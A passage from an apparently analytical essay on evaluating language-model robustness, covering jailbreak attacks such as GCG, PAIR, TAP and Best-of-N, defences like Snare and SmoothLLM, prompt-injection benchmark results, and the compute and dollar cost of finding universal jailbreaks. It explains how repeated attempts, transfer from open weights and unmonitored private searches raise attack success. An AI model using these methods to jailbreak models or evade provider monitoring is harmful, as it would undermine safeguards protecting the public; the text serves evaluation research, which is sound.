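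The target text can also suit some models better than others. Beyer and colleagues measured the loss of a "Sure, here's" answer to a harmless request for a blog post. The loss was extremely high for several models with extra safety training, including one with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. They suspect that similar phrases appeared in the safety training data. An attack that aims for this phrase starts at a disadvantage on such models, which makes them look more robust even if they are no harder to jailbreak.

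R2D2, for example, was adversarially trained against GCG, and so in effect against the evaluators' loss function. It is also relatively robust to other attacks that aim for the same target texts, but it remains vulnerable to PAIR, which depends much less on those texts.

### One answer can hide a failure

Most evaluations use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token and so gives one fixed answer per prompt. Deployed chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next.

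An attack can make progress over hundreds of steps while the measured success rate stays at zero. Suppose a suffix raises the chance of a harmful answer from zero to 5%, but the most likely answer is still a refusal. A test with greedy decoding records a failed attack. If the evaluator samples 50 answers instead, the chance of seeing at least one harmful answer is about 92%.

Evaluations can also understate robustness, since a suffix that works under greedy decoding may fail on most random samples. Beyer and colleagues therefore recommend sampling several answers under realistic settings and judging each one separately. AdversariaLLM supports this, and by default tests the current suffix at every step. It also records the effort spent on finding a prompt separately from the effort spent on sampling answers, because the number of attempts itself affects the result.

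Even greedy decoding can give a different answer to the same prompt when evaluators save time by processing prompts of different lengths together, because this introduces small numerical differences. For Llama-3.1-8B, the usual code gave the same answer over 256 tokens as processing each prompt alone only 19% of the time, compared with 71% for AdversariaLLM's version.

### Snare: no successes in 4,000 steps

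The Snare defence is designed to disrupt the search for a suffix. Du and colleagues chose 100 "trap" tokens that rarely appear in ordinary text, then fine-tuned models so that adding a trap token lowers the attack's loss without making the model comply. The training also shapes the gradient so that trap tokens look like the best swaps. An attack should then either stall or produce a suffix containing trap tokens, which the developer can detect.

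One experiment ran GCG for longer on a defended Qwen-2.5-7B model, and gave the attacker full knowledge of the trap tokens, to test whether more steps would get past the defence.

| GCG steps | Average loss | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.190 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 1.070 | 0% |
| 4,000 | 0.952 | 0% |

Du and colleagues conclude that extra steps increase the attacker's computation but not the success rate. The table shows this for this attack and this range of steps, but it is much weaker evidence that the model is robust.

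Each doubling lowered the loss by about 0.12, with no sign of levelling off. If these figures are averages per token, the probability of a typical ten-token target text rose from about 1 in 150,000 to 1 in 14,000. A success rate based on one answer per request would not show such an increase, although a more likely target text would not guarantee a jailbreak.

Du and colleagues' standard settings also have GCG try only 64 candidates per step, instead of the default 512. If the long runs kept that setting, the longest run tested 256,000 candidates in 4,000 steps. That is the same number as a default run of 500 steps, although the longer run computed eight times as many gradients.

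GCG with 64 candidates and 500 steps succeeded on only 28% of requests, even without the defence. A random-search attack, which Du and colleagues call JSAA, succeeded on 94% against the same undefended model. An attack that fails on most requests to an undefended model is a poor test of a defended one, however many steps it runs.

Du and colleagues also use an unusual success rate, which excludes any jailbreak whose prompt contains enough trap tokens for the developer to trace it. Across their main tests of five attacks on three models, 8.27% of attempts produced a harmful answer, but the reported success rate was 1.00%. This exclusion probably matters less for the long runs. In a related test where the attacker avoided all the trap tokens, only 1% of the final prompts contained one, so tracing could have hidden very few successes.

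Other attacks succeeded against the same defended model. Du and colleagues tested it with PAIR and with DrAttack, which breaks a request into parts and rewords it. They did not apply tracing to these attacks, so traced jailbreaks are not an issue here.

| Attack on Qwen-2.5-7B | No defence | Snare |
|---|---|---|
| DrAttack | 56% | 21% |
| PAIR, three conversations of three rounds | 14% | 10% |

PAIR jailbroke the defended model on one request in ten with at most nine prompts per request, while GCG failed on every request in 4,000 steps. Snare barely reduced PAIR's success. GCG's failure in the long runs therefore mostly reflects the limits of GCG, whose gradients Snare is designed to misdirect. Evaluators of image classifiers would call this gradient masking.

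### What a flat curve under one attack can show

A success curve may go flat because of either the model or the search. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) directly tested which was responsible in prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes, such as a web page.

Its method, Checkpoint-GCG, uses copies of the model saved while the developer was training the defence. The attack first finds a suffix for an early copy, which is easier to attack, then uses that suffix as the starting point for the next copy, and so on until it reaches the finished model. Almost half of the successful attacks needed fewer than 1,000 steps in total, though some took several thousand.

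The researchers then gave ordinary GCG as many steps on each sample as Checkpoint-GCG had used. The extra steps did not raise its success rate, and it still failed on most samples. Working suffixes existed, but ordinary GCG was searching in the wrong places. Outsiders rarely have access to these saved copies, so the result doesn't show that a real attacker would succeed as easily. Developers have them and can use them to check whether a flat curve is misleading.

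Tests of SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, show how much the choice of attack matters. SmoothLLM makes several copies of each prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. This works well against GCG's suffixes because small changes easily break them. *SmoothLLM* (2023) reports that GCG's success rate fell below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama-2.

Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on SmoothLLM. The defence has no usable gradient, so they optimised suffixes against a differentiable stand-in and transferred them to the real defence. These suffixes did no better than ordinary ones. The defence may be strong, or the stand-in may have been a poor approximation of it.

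Du and colleagues later included SmoothLLM in their comparison, along with attacks that don't rely on gradients. AutoDAN, for example, evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm.

| Attack | Qwen-2.5-7B, no defence | Qwen-2.5-7B, SmoothLLM | Vicuna-13B, no defence | Vicuna-13B, SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 28% | 10% | 71% | 2% |
| AutoDAN | 61% | 60% | 49% | 46% |
| Random search (JSAA) | 94% | 80% | 77% | 69% |

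On these two models, SmoothLLM stops most GCG attacks but hardly any AutoDAN attacks. The random-search results also conflict with Robey's, which put that attack's success rate near zero under SmoothLLM. On a third model, LLaMA-3-8B, Du and colleagues found a success rate of only 3%, so the defence's effectiveness may depend heavily on the model. The two evaluations also used different judges.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found the same weakness on a larger scale in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They adapted their attacks to twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

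### Attacking the embeddings directly

An attacker who has the model's weights can avoid the search over tokens by changing the embeddings directly. Embeddings are continuous, so PGD works much as it does on images. AdversariaLLM includes such an attack, and a hybrid that repeatedly converts the altered embeddings back into real tokens.

Every text suffix is also a sequence of embeddings, so an embedding attack searches a space that contains every suffix of the same length. But most embeddings match no token, and someone who uses a model through a chat window cannot enter those. A successful embedding attack is therefore a direct threat only to models whose weights the attacker can obtain.

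For other models, an embedding attack can still help to explain a flat curve. If it quickly produces harmful answers where GCG found none, the model can still produce them, and GCG may have failed only because searching over tokens is hard. If both attacks fail, the evaluator should try a different target text before concluding that the model is robust, because both attacks usually use the same one.

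## How does the number of attempts change the measured safety of a language model?

An attacker who uses a language model through a chat window cannot compute its gradients, so they send a prompt, read the answer and try again. Each attempt is the counterpart of an attack iteration and requires one target call, meaning a single response from the model under attack. Testing with too few attempts makes a language model look safer than it is, just as running too few PGD steps makes an image classifier look more robust than it is.

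### Success within B attempts

ASR@B is the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds at least once within B target calls. It can only rise as B grows, because one success per request is enough. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all B attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴮ, so:

ASR@B = 1 − (1 − p)ᴮ

If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, an attack succeeds 2% of the time with one attempt, about 18% with 10 and 87% with 100. A developer could truthfully report that this model withstands 98% of attacks if each is limited to one attempt, or 13% if each is allowed 100.

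Real attempts are not independent, mainly because some requests are much harder to get answered than others. Suppose each attempt has a 4% chance of success on half of the requests and no chance on the rest. The average is still 2% per attempt, and the success rate after 10 attempts is 17%, close to what the formula gives. But after 100 attempts it is 49% instead of 87%, because the easy requests succeed early and later attempts go mostly to requests that cannot succeed. The rate can never pass 50%, since half of the requests have no chance.

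Attempts on the same request also affect each other. Under greedy decoding, for example, sending the same prompt again normally adds nothing. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better on the tenth attempt than on the first, which raises the success rate above the formula's prediction.

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, proposes a measure of how much an attack's success rate varies between requests. They run the attack many times on each request and take the standard deviation β of the per-request success rates. If m is the average success rate and repeated runs on one request are independent, then the success rate within two attempts (ASR@2) equals 2m − m² − β². With m = 50%, a second attempt raises success to 75% if every request is equally hard (β = 0), but adds nothing if the attack always succeeds on half of the requests and never on the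 rest (β = 50%).

Xu and colleagues call β "attack stability" and treat a low value as a sign of a reliable attack. But an attack that always fails also has a β of zero, so β is useful only when read together with the average.

Few researchers report anything like this. Xu and colleagues write that 20 of the 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys they compared judged attacks by success rate alone, although their comparison table marks only 18. Seven of the 28 covered how many tokens or how much time an attack uses, and none covered stability.

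### Rankings that reverse with the budget

In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 11 published attacks the same limit on calls to the target model. They counted every response the target generated, including refusals, and stopped at the first success. They measured attacks by calls because outsiders can count calls to any model. Risk–compute curves, which plot success against computation, need figures that outsiders can only estimate for closed models.

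Two of the attacks changed rank on Llama-3.1-8B as the number of calls increased. TAP, which like PAIR uses a second language model to revise its prompts, succeeded on 60.5% of 200 harmful requests within five calls. Best-of-N (BoN), which tries random variants of a prompt, succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, BoN had succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%.

He and colleagues also report an average of 16.2 calls per request for TAP and 27.4 for BoN, counting each failed request as 100 calls. Excluding failed requests, TAP averaged about 8 calls and BoN about 24. A test that stopped at five calls would have missed more than half of BoN's eventual successes and about a third of TAP's.

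The table gives success within 100 calls, with the average number of calls in brackets. CodeAttack has only eight fixed prompts, so its figures are for eight calls.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoN | 96.0% (27.4) | 71.0% (60.9) | 54.5% (64.2) |
| TAP | 91.5% (16.2) | 22.5% (85.7) | 85.0% (27.5) |
| PAIR | 79.5% (28.5) | 30.5% (78.8) | 78.5% (29.2) |
| CodeAttack | 95.5% | 83.5% | 89.0% |
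| ReNeLLM | 99.0% (2.5) | 97.0% (7.1) | 98.5% (3.8) |

Which attack does better at a large budget depends on the model. At 100 calls, BoN leads TAP by 48.5 points on gpt-oss-120b but trails it by 30.5 on GPT-4o. He and colleagues suggest that the gpt-oss models word their refusals so uniformly that they gave little useful information to another attack, which chooses its strategy from the target's responses. The same could be true of TAP.

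ReNeLLM's curve flattens within a few calls because it has already succeeded on almost all the requests. CodeAttack's curve flattens after eight calls because it has only eight prompts. He and colleagues used greedy decoding, so repeating a prompt would have produced the same response. With random sampling, repeating the eight prompts might produce more successes.

He and colleagues tested newer models on 100 other requests, with a different judge and a budget of 20 calls. BoN succeeded on 7% of requests to GPT-5, 2% to Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12% to Claude Sonnet 4.6. ReCode, which they built from the most efficient parts of the other attacks, succeeded on 85%, 80% and 46%, respectively. Its successes on GPT-5 took about five calls on average. At this budget, the choice of attack affected the success rate far more than a few extra attempts would have.

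As He and colleagues acknowledge, counting target calls leaves out the length of the prompts, the price of using the model and the human work that went into writing fixed prompts. ReNeLLM needs few target calls partly because it first does much of its work on a second model. The comparison also excludes attacks that unfold over a conversation.

### Successes in the first few steps

BoN's steady gains suggest that evaluators should allow many attempts. Franco (2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, based on tests of three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Franco attacked each model with 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

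TAP succeeded on 8.52% of requests to Opus 4.8, 5.02% to Fable 5 and 8.75% to Fable 5.1. On Fable 5, 247 of the 477 successes came at the first step, as did 364 of the 670 on Fable 5.1. Franco concludes that further iterations do little to help the attacker.

The concentration is real. If every step had the same small chance of success, each of the three steps would account for about a third of the successes, but the first accounts for more than half. Even so, the later steps nearly doubled the success rate. By these counts, stopping after one step would have given 3.2% instead of 6.1% on Fable 5, and 4.7% instead of 8.6% on Fable 5.1. (The totals of 477 and 670 don't match the 393 and 685 successes that the judges confirmed, so the breakdown seems to use a somewhat different set.)

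Franco's searches were also short. TAP stopped after three steps and kept at most four branches, so it probably made about a dozen target calls per request. PAIR ran eight parallel conversations of up to 12 rounds each, but Franco's breakdown covers only the first five rounds. These results show how success accumulates over a short search, but not whether it would keep rising over 100 calls, as BoN's did on Llama-3.1-8B.

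False alarms may have shortened the searches further. A quick scorer was used during each attack to decide whether it had succeeded and could stop. The five judges later rejected 84.5% of the PAIR successes that this scorer had flagged on Opus 4.8. If those attacks stopped at a false alarm, they never used their remaining attempts. Missing any later successes would lower the measured success rate and make the genuine successes look more concentrated in the first rounds.

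Part of the flattening may come from the models themselves. If a safeguard blocks requests on some topics however they are worded, more attempts at those requests will fail, as in the example where half of the requests could never succeed. Fable 5 returned an empty response to 43.9% of the attacks in the tests that all three models faced, compared with 9.0% for Opus 4.8. Among the TAP attacks that got a response, success rates were almost equal, at 9.74% for Fable 5 and 10.13% for Opus 4.8.

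Search also helps attacks more against some models than others. Franco compared TAP with PAP, a persuasion attack that makes one attempt without feedback.

| Model | PAP, one attempt | TAP, up to three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 3.00% | 8.52% |
| Fable 5 | 0.42% | 5.02% |
| Fable 5.1 | 7.63% | 8.75% |

Fable 5 is 18 times as safe as Fable 5.1 when measured by a single attempt, but only 1.7 times as safe under TAP. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may have inflated its rates, but that could hardly explain why the gap is so much wider with a single attempt than under TAP.

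The success rate tends to level off early when requests divide sharply into easy and blocked ones, or when the attack soon runs out of new ideas. It keeps rising when most requests have a small chance of success on each attempt and the attack keeps producing really different prompts. An evaluator can't know in advance which case applies to a new model, so the evaluator has to run the attack past the point where the success rate seems to level off.

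### Discounting slow successes

*Beyond Attack Success Rate*, which came up earlier for its remarks on GCG, proposes to include the number of steps in the score itself. The reasoning is that every extra call gives a deployed system another chance to notice the attack and intervene. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* scores each request as follows:

score = max(0, S − c · (K/N)²)

S is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, K is the number of calls after the first, and N is the largest number allowed. The penalty c is 0.2, so an immediate success scores 1 and the slowest possible success scores 0.8. The discounted success rate, ASR_STEP, is the average score over all requests.

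| Model | GCG, 250 steps: plain / discounted | PAIR, 20 steps: plain / discounted | PAP, one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 54.0% / 45.3% | 17.0% / 13.6% | 16.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.0% / 39.0% | 31.0% / 24.8% | 25.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 53.0% / 45.1% | 60.0% / 48.0% | 60.8% |

All three discounted PAIR scores are exactly 80% of the plain ones, so every success received the full penalty. PAIR ran all 20 rounds in these experiments, and the penalty seems to be based on all of them, even if an early round had already succeeded. The discount therefore doesn't measure how soon the attack worked.

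For GCG, K is the step that produced the suffix with the lowest loss. The paper says that this step often comes early, but the discounts in its scores suggest that it typically came 86–90% of the way through the run (taking the root mean square), or after roughly 220 of the 250 steps.

A more basic problem with the formula is that the penalty depends on the share of the budget used. A success after ten extra calls loses 0.05 points if N is 20, but only 0.0003 if N is 250. An evaluator could therefore improve an attack's score by allowing it more steps. GCG also needs the model's weights, so the attacker can run the search on a private copy, where the calls aren't monitored. Publishing the whole curve of ASR@B avoids these problems and lets readers apply whatever penalty suits their system.

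### What developers publish about repeated attempts

Most figures that track the number of attempts against recent commercial models come from tests of prompt injection against AI agents. Companies and governments now work together on these tests. For example, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who report on a large public prompt-injection competition, include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, the security firm Gray Swan, and the British and American government testing institutes.

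The table collects results for four Anthropic models. The last column shows what the one-attempt rate would imply if attempts were independent.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, same benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | 100% |
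| Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, same newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

In the Opus 4.5 figures from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the share of cases broken keeps rising with more attempts, but more slowly. The first attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. Between the tenth attempt and the hundredth, each attempt broke only about 0.65% of the cases still unbroken, yet those 90 attempts produced almost half of all the successes.

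For Opus 4.6, the setting mattered more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that the attack never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. In the graphical interface, Anthropic's added safeguards lowered the attack's success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. These percentages match 11/14 and 8/14, so the test may have covered as few as 14 scenarios, which would make the drop a difference of only three scenarios.

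The Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 figures come from a harder benchmark, so the table does not show a fall from 63% to 2%. TechFeed reports that Gray Swan, Anthropic and the two government institutes built this benchmark because Claude models had almost reached the best possible score on the older one. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, selected because they work in many situations.

If the average success rate per attempt stayed the same, 2.0% after 15 attempts would become about 13% after 100. That rate usually falls as the easy cases run out, so the true figure for these attacks is probably lower. An attacker who designs new attacks for Opus 5 might do better.

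The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 also withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample of what browser agents encounter, the share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as 2.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Attackers don't pick scenarios at random, so this limit may understate the risk.

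If a thousand agents each read a web page once, an attacker who has hidden an instruction in it gets a thousand attempts without sending more prompts. The one-attempt rate then estimates the share of those agents that will obey, while the rate after many attempts is closer to the chance that at least one will.

Good results on injection are also weak evidence of how a model handles harmful requests from the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on the external injection benchmark, but reports that it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. This fits Franco's finding that a single persuasive prompt worked unusually well on Fable 5.1.

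### Percentages without an attempt count

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that Astra does better on these tests, but it doesn't show how Astra would fare against an attacker who keeps trying. After ten attempts per request, the attacker's success rate would still be 8.5% if the same requests always got through and the rest never did, but it would reach 59% if every request had an independent 8.5% chance on each attempt.

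The same uncertainty affects a safeguard that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in mid-2026. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the safeguard blocks one known jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". A technique that gets through 1% of the time would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. The reported rate also covers only that technique, so it gives no estimate for a new one.

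OpenAI also retests its models against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra cites these tests, along with new rounds of automated attacks, as evidence that the model is "significantly more robust" than its predecessor, including in longer interactions. The retests show that old weaknesses have not returned, but they don't measure how many attempts it takes to find a new one.

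### Expert effort

In some tests, specialists look for weaknesses by hand. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious cyber use this way. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied.

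ASR@B counts attempts separately for each request, but the experts searched for a universal jailbreak once and could then reuse it. A standard attack might fail 100 times on each of those queries, while someone who knows the jailbreak needs perhaps one attempt. The relevant measure for such an attacker is the effort it took to find the jailbreak, which no per-request success rate includes.

Developers sometimes publish their testing effort in hours. VentureBeat's comparison of company disclosures gives a figure of 5,000 hours of expert testing for GPT-5. Without a record of when testers found each weakness, nobody can tell whether discoveries had become rare by the end or were continuing at a steady rate.

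When experts fail to find a jailbreak, that doesn't prove none exists, just as a failed PGD run doesn't prove a model is robust. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, and earlier judged in Fable 5's system card that breaking that model's cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". These are informed judgements about particular searches, and a longer search or a different team might still find a jailbreak.

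## Is a model robust if attacking it is merely expensive?

Anyone could break most encryption by trying every possible key, but it still counts as secure because the search would take far longer than any attacker has. Security researchers call the effort needed to break a system its work factor. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Under Pressure* that developers of language models should likewise aim to make attacks take more effort than realistic attackers can put in, instead of aiming for perfect robustness.

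Carlini and colleagues largely reject the idea that a model is robust because attacking it takes a lot of computation. They ask evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" attacker, whatever the purpose of the test. If few attackers can run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000, a defence gains almost nothing by making an attack ten times as long. Some researchers attack a model only to learn whether it ever fails, or how far it is from human perception, and for them the amount of computation doesn't matter. It can count as protection only when the aim is to stop real attackers.

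Even then, it matters how much extra computation the attacker needs. Adding one bit to an encryption key doubles the attacker's search and adds almost no work for the defender. A defence that makes an attack ten times as long, as a one-time increase, offers far less protection.

### Measuring the cost of a jailbreak

Suppose one model complies with a harmful request on the first attempt and another only on the tenth. Within ten attempts, the attack success rate is 100% for both. To show the difference, Ehghaghi and colleagues count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications in a computation. A forward pass takes about 2NL FLOPs, where N is the number of parameters and L the number of tokens. Their total includes the target model, any model that writes the attacker's prompts, and the judge that checks each answer.

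They then draw a risk–compute curve. For each step limit up to ten, it shows the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded and the average computation used per request. An attack stops at its first success, so easy requests add little to the average. They use the curve to find C@0.5, the average computation at which the success rate first reaches 50%.

The table gives C@0.5 in TFLOPs (trillions of operations) for 200 harmful requests. JailBroken is an attack that takes little compute and puts the request into a randomly chosen stock template. The table includes Tulu 3, an open family of models, after its first stage of fine-tuning (SFT) and after its last.

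| Model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B, SFT | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

Breaking the 7B version of Qwen2.5 with GCG took 20 times as much computation as breaking the 0.5B version. Part of this increase comes from the larger model's size rather than its robustness, because it has about 15 times as many parameters and each pass through it takes about 15 times as much computation. The developer also uses that extra computation on every answer to a user. The larger model was also more robust, since GCG's success rate after ten steps was 73%, compared with 99% for the smaller model.

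JailBroken's cost rose only 2.8-fold, and Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger size protects a model against expensive attacks but hardly against cheap ones. Their accounting exaggerates the contrast, because most of JailBroken's cost comes from the judge, an 8B model that processes a long input and costs the same whatever the target. An attacker who judges the answers personally avoids this cost.

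All of these costs are small in absolute terms. A GCG run over 200 requests took between three and ten hours on one graphics processor, or one to three minutes per request. At a rental price of a dollar an hour, each request costs at most five cents.

The "not reached" entries are easy to misread because every run stopped after at most ten steps. With 128 candidate suffixes per step, GCG tried no more than 1,280 candidates per request, compared with 256,000 under its default settings. Its success rate when the runs ended was 31% on the SFT version of Tulu 3 and 36% on Qwen3-4B. The experiment did not test what the rates would be after hundreds of steps.

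An attacker can also choose the easiest attack, so the lowest figure in each row matters most. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training. That training raised the lowest figure by 16%, but it seems to have made the model easier to attack with GCG.

The curves also measure only the attacker's effort, while the work-factor argument compares that effort with the gain. Ehghaghi and colleagues count every jailbreak as equally valuable and leave weighting by harm to future work. Without an estimate of the gain, we can't tell whether a jailbreak is worth 400 TFLOPs to an attacker.

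### Paying once and using the attack many times

An attacker who spends C dollars finding an attack and uses it n times pays C/n per use. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated C for four commercial models. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which they defined as prompts that work on at least 75% of the test requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Their simulated attacker tried random combinations of known techniques until one passed.

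Finding a universal jailbreak this way cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Spread over 1,000 harmful requests, the higher cost comes to about 28 cents per request. Neither C@0.5 nor ASR@B accounts for this saving from reusing a jailbreak.

The same search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues estimate with 95% confidence that, if one exists among attacks of this kind, finding it would cost more than $14,200 in any one field. That is much more than $58, but the figure depends on how many candidates they tested. They also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, and such attacks are often stronger.

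Attackers can also switch models. Making one model expensive to break does little to protect the public if an equally capable model can be broken for $58. In biology, though, the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models, so switching between them would not have helped this attacker.

### Where cost protects and where it doesn't

The cost argument is strongest when the developer controls access. Timm and colleagues' estimates include only the price of using the model, but the search is also easy to notice. Even on Grok 4.5, where 63 of 1,000 random candidates were universal in at least one field, an attacker would have to try about 16 candidates on average to find one. Testing each with eight requests and confirming the successful one with about 100 more would take over 200 harmful requests. A provider that watches for such requests can block the account long before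 the search ends, which keeps the attacker at the low end of the ASR@B curve.

He and colleagues object to FLOPs as a common measure because they combine resources that have different practical limits. An attacker can easily rent a second processor but may struggle to replace a blocked account. The number of calls is probably the better measure of an attack's difficulty when the model is behind a monitored service. If the model's weights are public, nobody monitors the attack, and computation is almost the only limit on the attacker.

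Public weights can also weaken the protection of closed models. Ehghaghi and colleagues computed GCG suffixes on one open model and tried them on another, Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed one. The suffixes worked on 15% of the requests in one benchmark and 6% in another, and more steps soon stopped helping. It is unclear how much compute this method saves. According to the results, the suffixes were computed on the 0.5B version of Qwen2.5, so each pass would take about one-sixteenth of the compute needed on the target. But the description of the experiment lists an 8B model, which would save almost nothing per pass. The paper also reports no direct attack on Qwen3-8B for comparison. Still, the attacker avoids most of the monitoring because the target receives only the finished prompts.

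### Better algorithms lower the price

An estimate of how much compute it takes to break a model holds only for the attacks that exist at the time. *Claudini* (2026) used AI agents to write new attack algorithms and compared them with 33 published methods. The target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that screens messages for harmful content. Each attack had a budget of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, about 750 times the GCG figure for the 7B Qwen2.5 model.

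The best published method succeeded on 47.5% of 40 harmful requests, and the best new one on 80%. On this test, C@0.5 would have changed from "not reached" to a finite number, even though the model was the same. Most of the improvement came from recombining and tuning existing methods, and the researchers released the code, so later attackers don't have to repeat the development work.

Screening candidates is another, simpler way to save. Timm and colleagues' attacker first tries each candidate on eight requests and runs the full test only if at least half work. Without this screening, their estimates would be roughly five to eleven times as high. Skill helps even more. When an experienced tester assembled the candidates, 77% were universal on Grok 4.5 in at least one field, compared with 6.3% of the random ones.

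Image attacks have also come to need less computation. The cycle check by Doldo and colleagues removed over 90% of PGD's iterations on some models without changing the result, and *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) reports that much of the computation in successive iterations is redundant. If a defence relies on making attacks take ten times as much computation, one such improvement could cancel the entire increase.

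### Robustness that rests on computational hardness

Cryptography has less of this weakness because the computation needed to break it grows so fast that ordinary improvements hardly matter. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) proved in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* that a classifier can have the same kind of protection, at least on a task built for the purpose.

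The construction starts with any classifier that is accurate on ordinary inputs but has adversarial examples. Each input carries a digital signature, a short code that only the holder of a private key can produce but that anyone can check with a public key. The new classifier returns the original classifier's output if the signature is valid and reports tampering if it is not.

An attacker who alters the input needs a valid signature for the altered version, and forging one means breaking the signature scheme. Each input also carries its public key, protected by an error-correcting code, so a small change can't replace it with a key of the attacker's own. An attacker with unlimited computing could try every possible signature until one passed. Adversarial examples therefore exist, but an efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of finding one. (Efficient here means that the computation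 grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input.)

A second construction always gives a label and never reports tampering. Its error rate is almost zero against efficient attackers but at least one half against attackers with unlimited computing power.

Both results assume that secure signatures exist, and both limit attackers by how many bits they change instead of how much they change pixel brightness. Most importantly, they assume that the source of the data signs every input, but photographs are not normally signed. If cameras did sign them, the check would catch altered files, but the network behind it would be as fragile as before. Garg and colleagues leave open whether a natural task such as image classification can be protected this way.

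Garg and colleagues also proved a converse. If a computer can efficiently generate a task's data, and attackers with unlimited computation do noticeably better on the task than efficient ones, then the task yields puzzles that almost always have a solution but that no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of solving. Proving such a gap for a real classifier, without assuming any cryptography, would therefore prove that P ≠ NP. Some tasks offer no such protection. They cite an earlier proof by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody that efficient attacks always exist if the components of the input are independent and the bound limits how many of them change.

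### How many queries an attack must make

A developer who limits queries wants a guarantee that attackers need more queries than the limit allows. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, note that theorists had mostly asked whether adversarial examples exist, and propose studying how many queries an attacker needs to find them. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, use a looser definition of a successful attack. The attacker has to cause only half the errors that someone with full knowledge of the classifier could cause, for 99% of the training sets the developer might have drawn.

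This attacker has unlimited computing and knows the task and the learning algorithm, but not the training set. Each query returns one of two labels, so q queries can produce at most 2^q different sequences of answers. The attacker can therefore choose between at most 2^q plans for perturbing inputs. If no plan works against more than a share s of the classifiers that training might have produced, all the plans together cover at most 2^q · s of them. That has to reach 0.99, which gives:

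q ≥ log₂(0.99 / s)

The more unpredictable the classifier's decision boundary, the smaller s is and the more queries the attacker needs. But the bound grows slowly because it is logarithmic. If each plan works against only one classifier in a million, the formula guarantees only that the attacker needs at least 20 queries.

The strongest example in the paper is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. On a task with two classes on parallel line segments, Głuch and Urbanke proved that an attacker who wants nearly all of the possible errors needs a number of queries at least proportional to the number of training examples. Each stretch of the boundary depends only on nearby examples, so an attacker who learns about one stretch learns little about the rest. Attacking a straight-line classifier on the same task would take only a fixed number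 of queries, because two binary searches are enough to locate the line.

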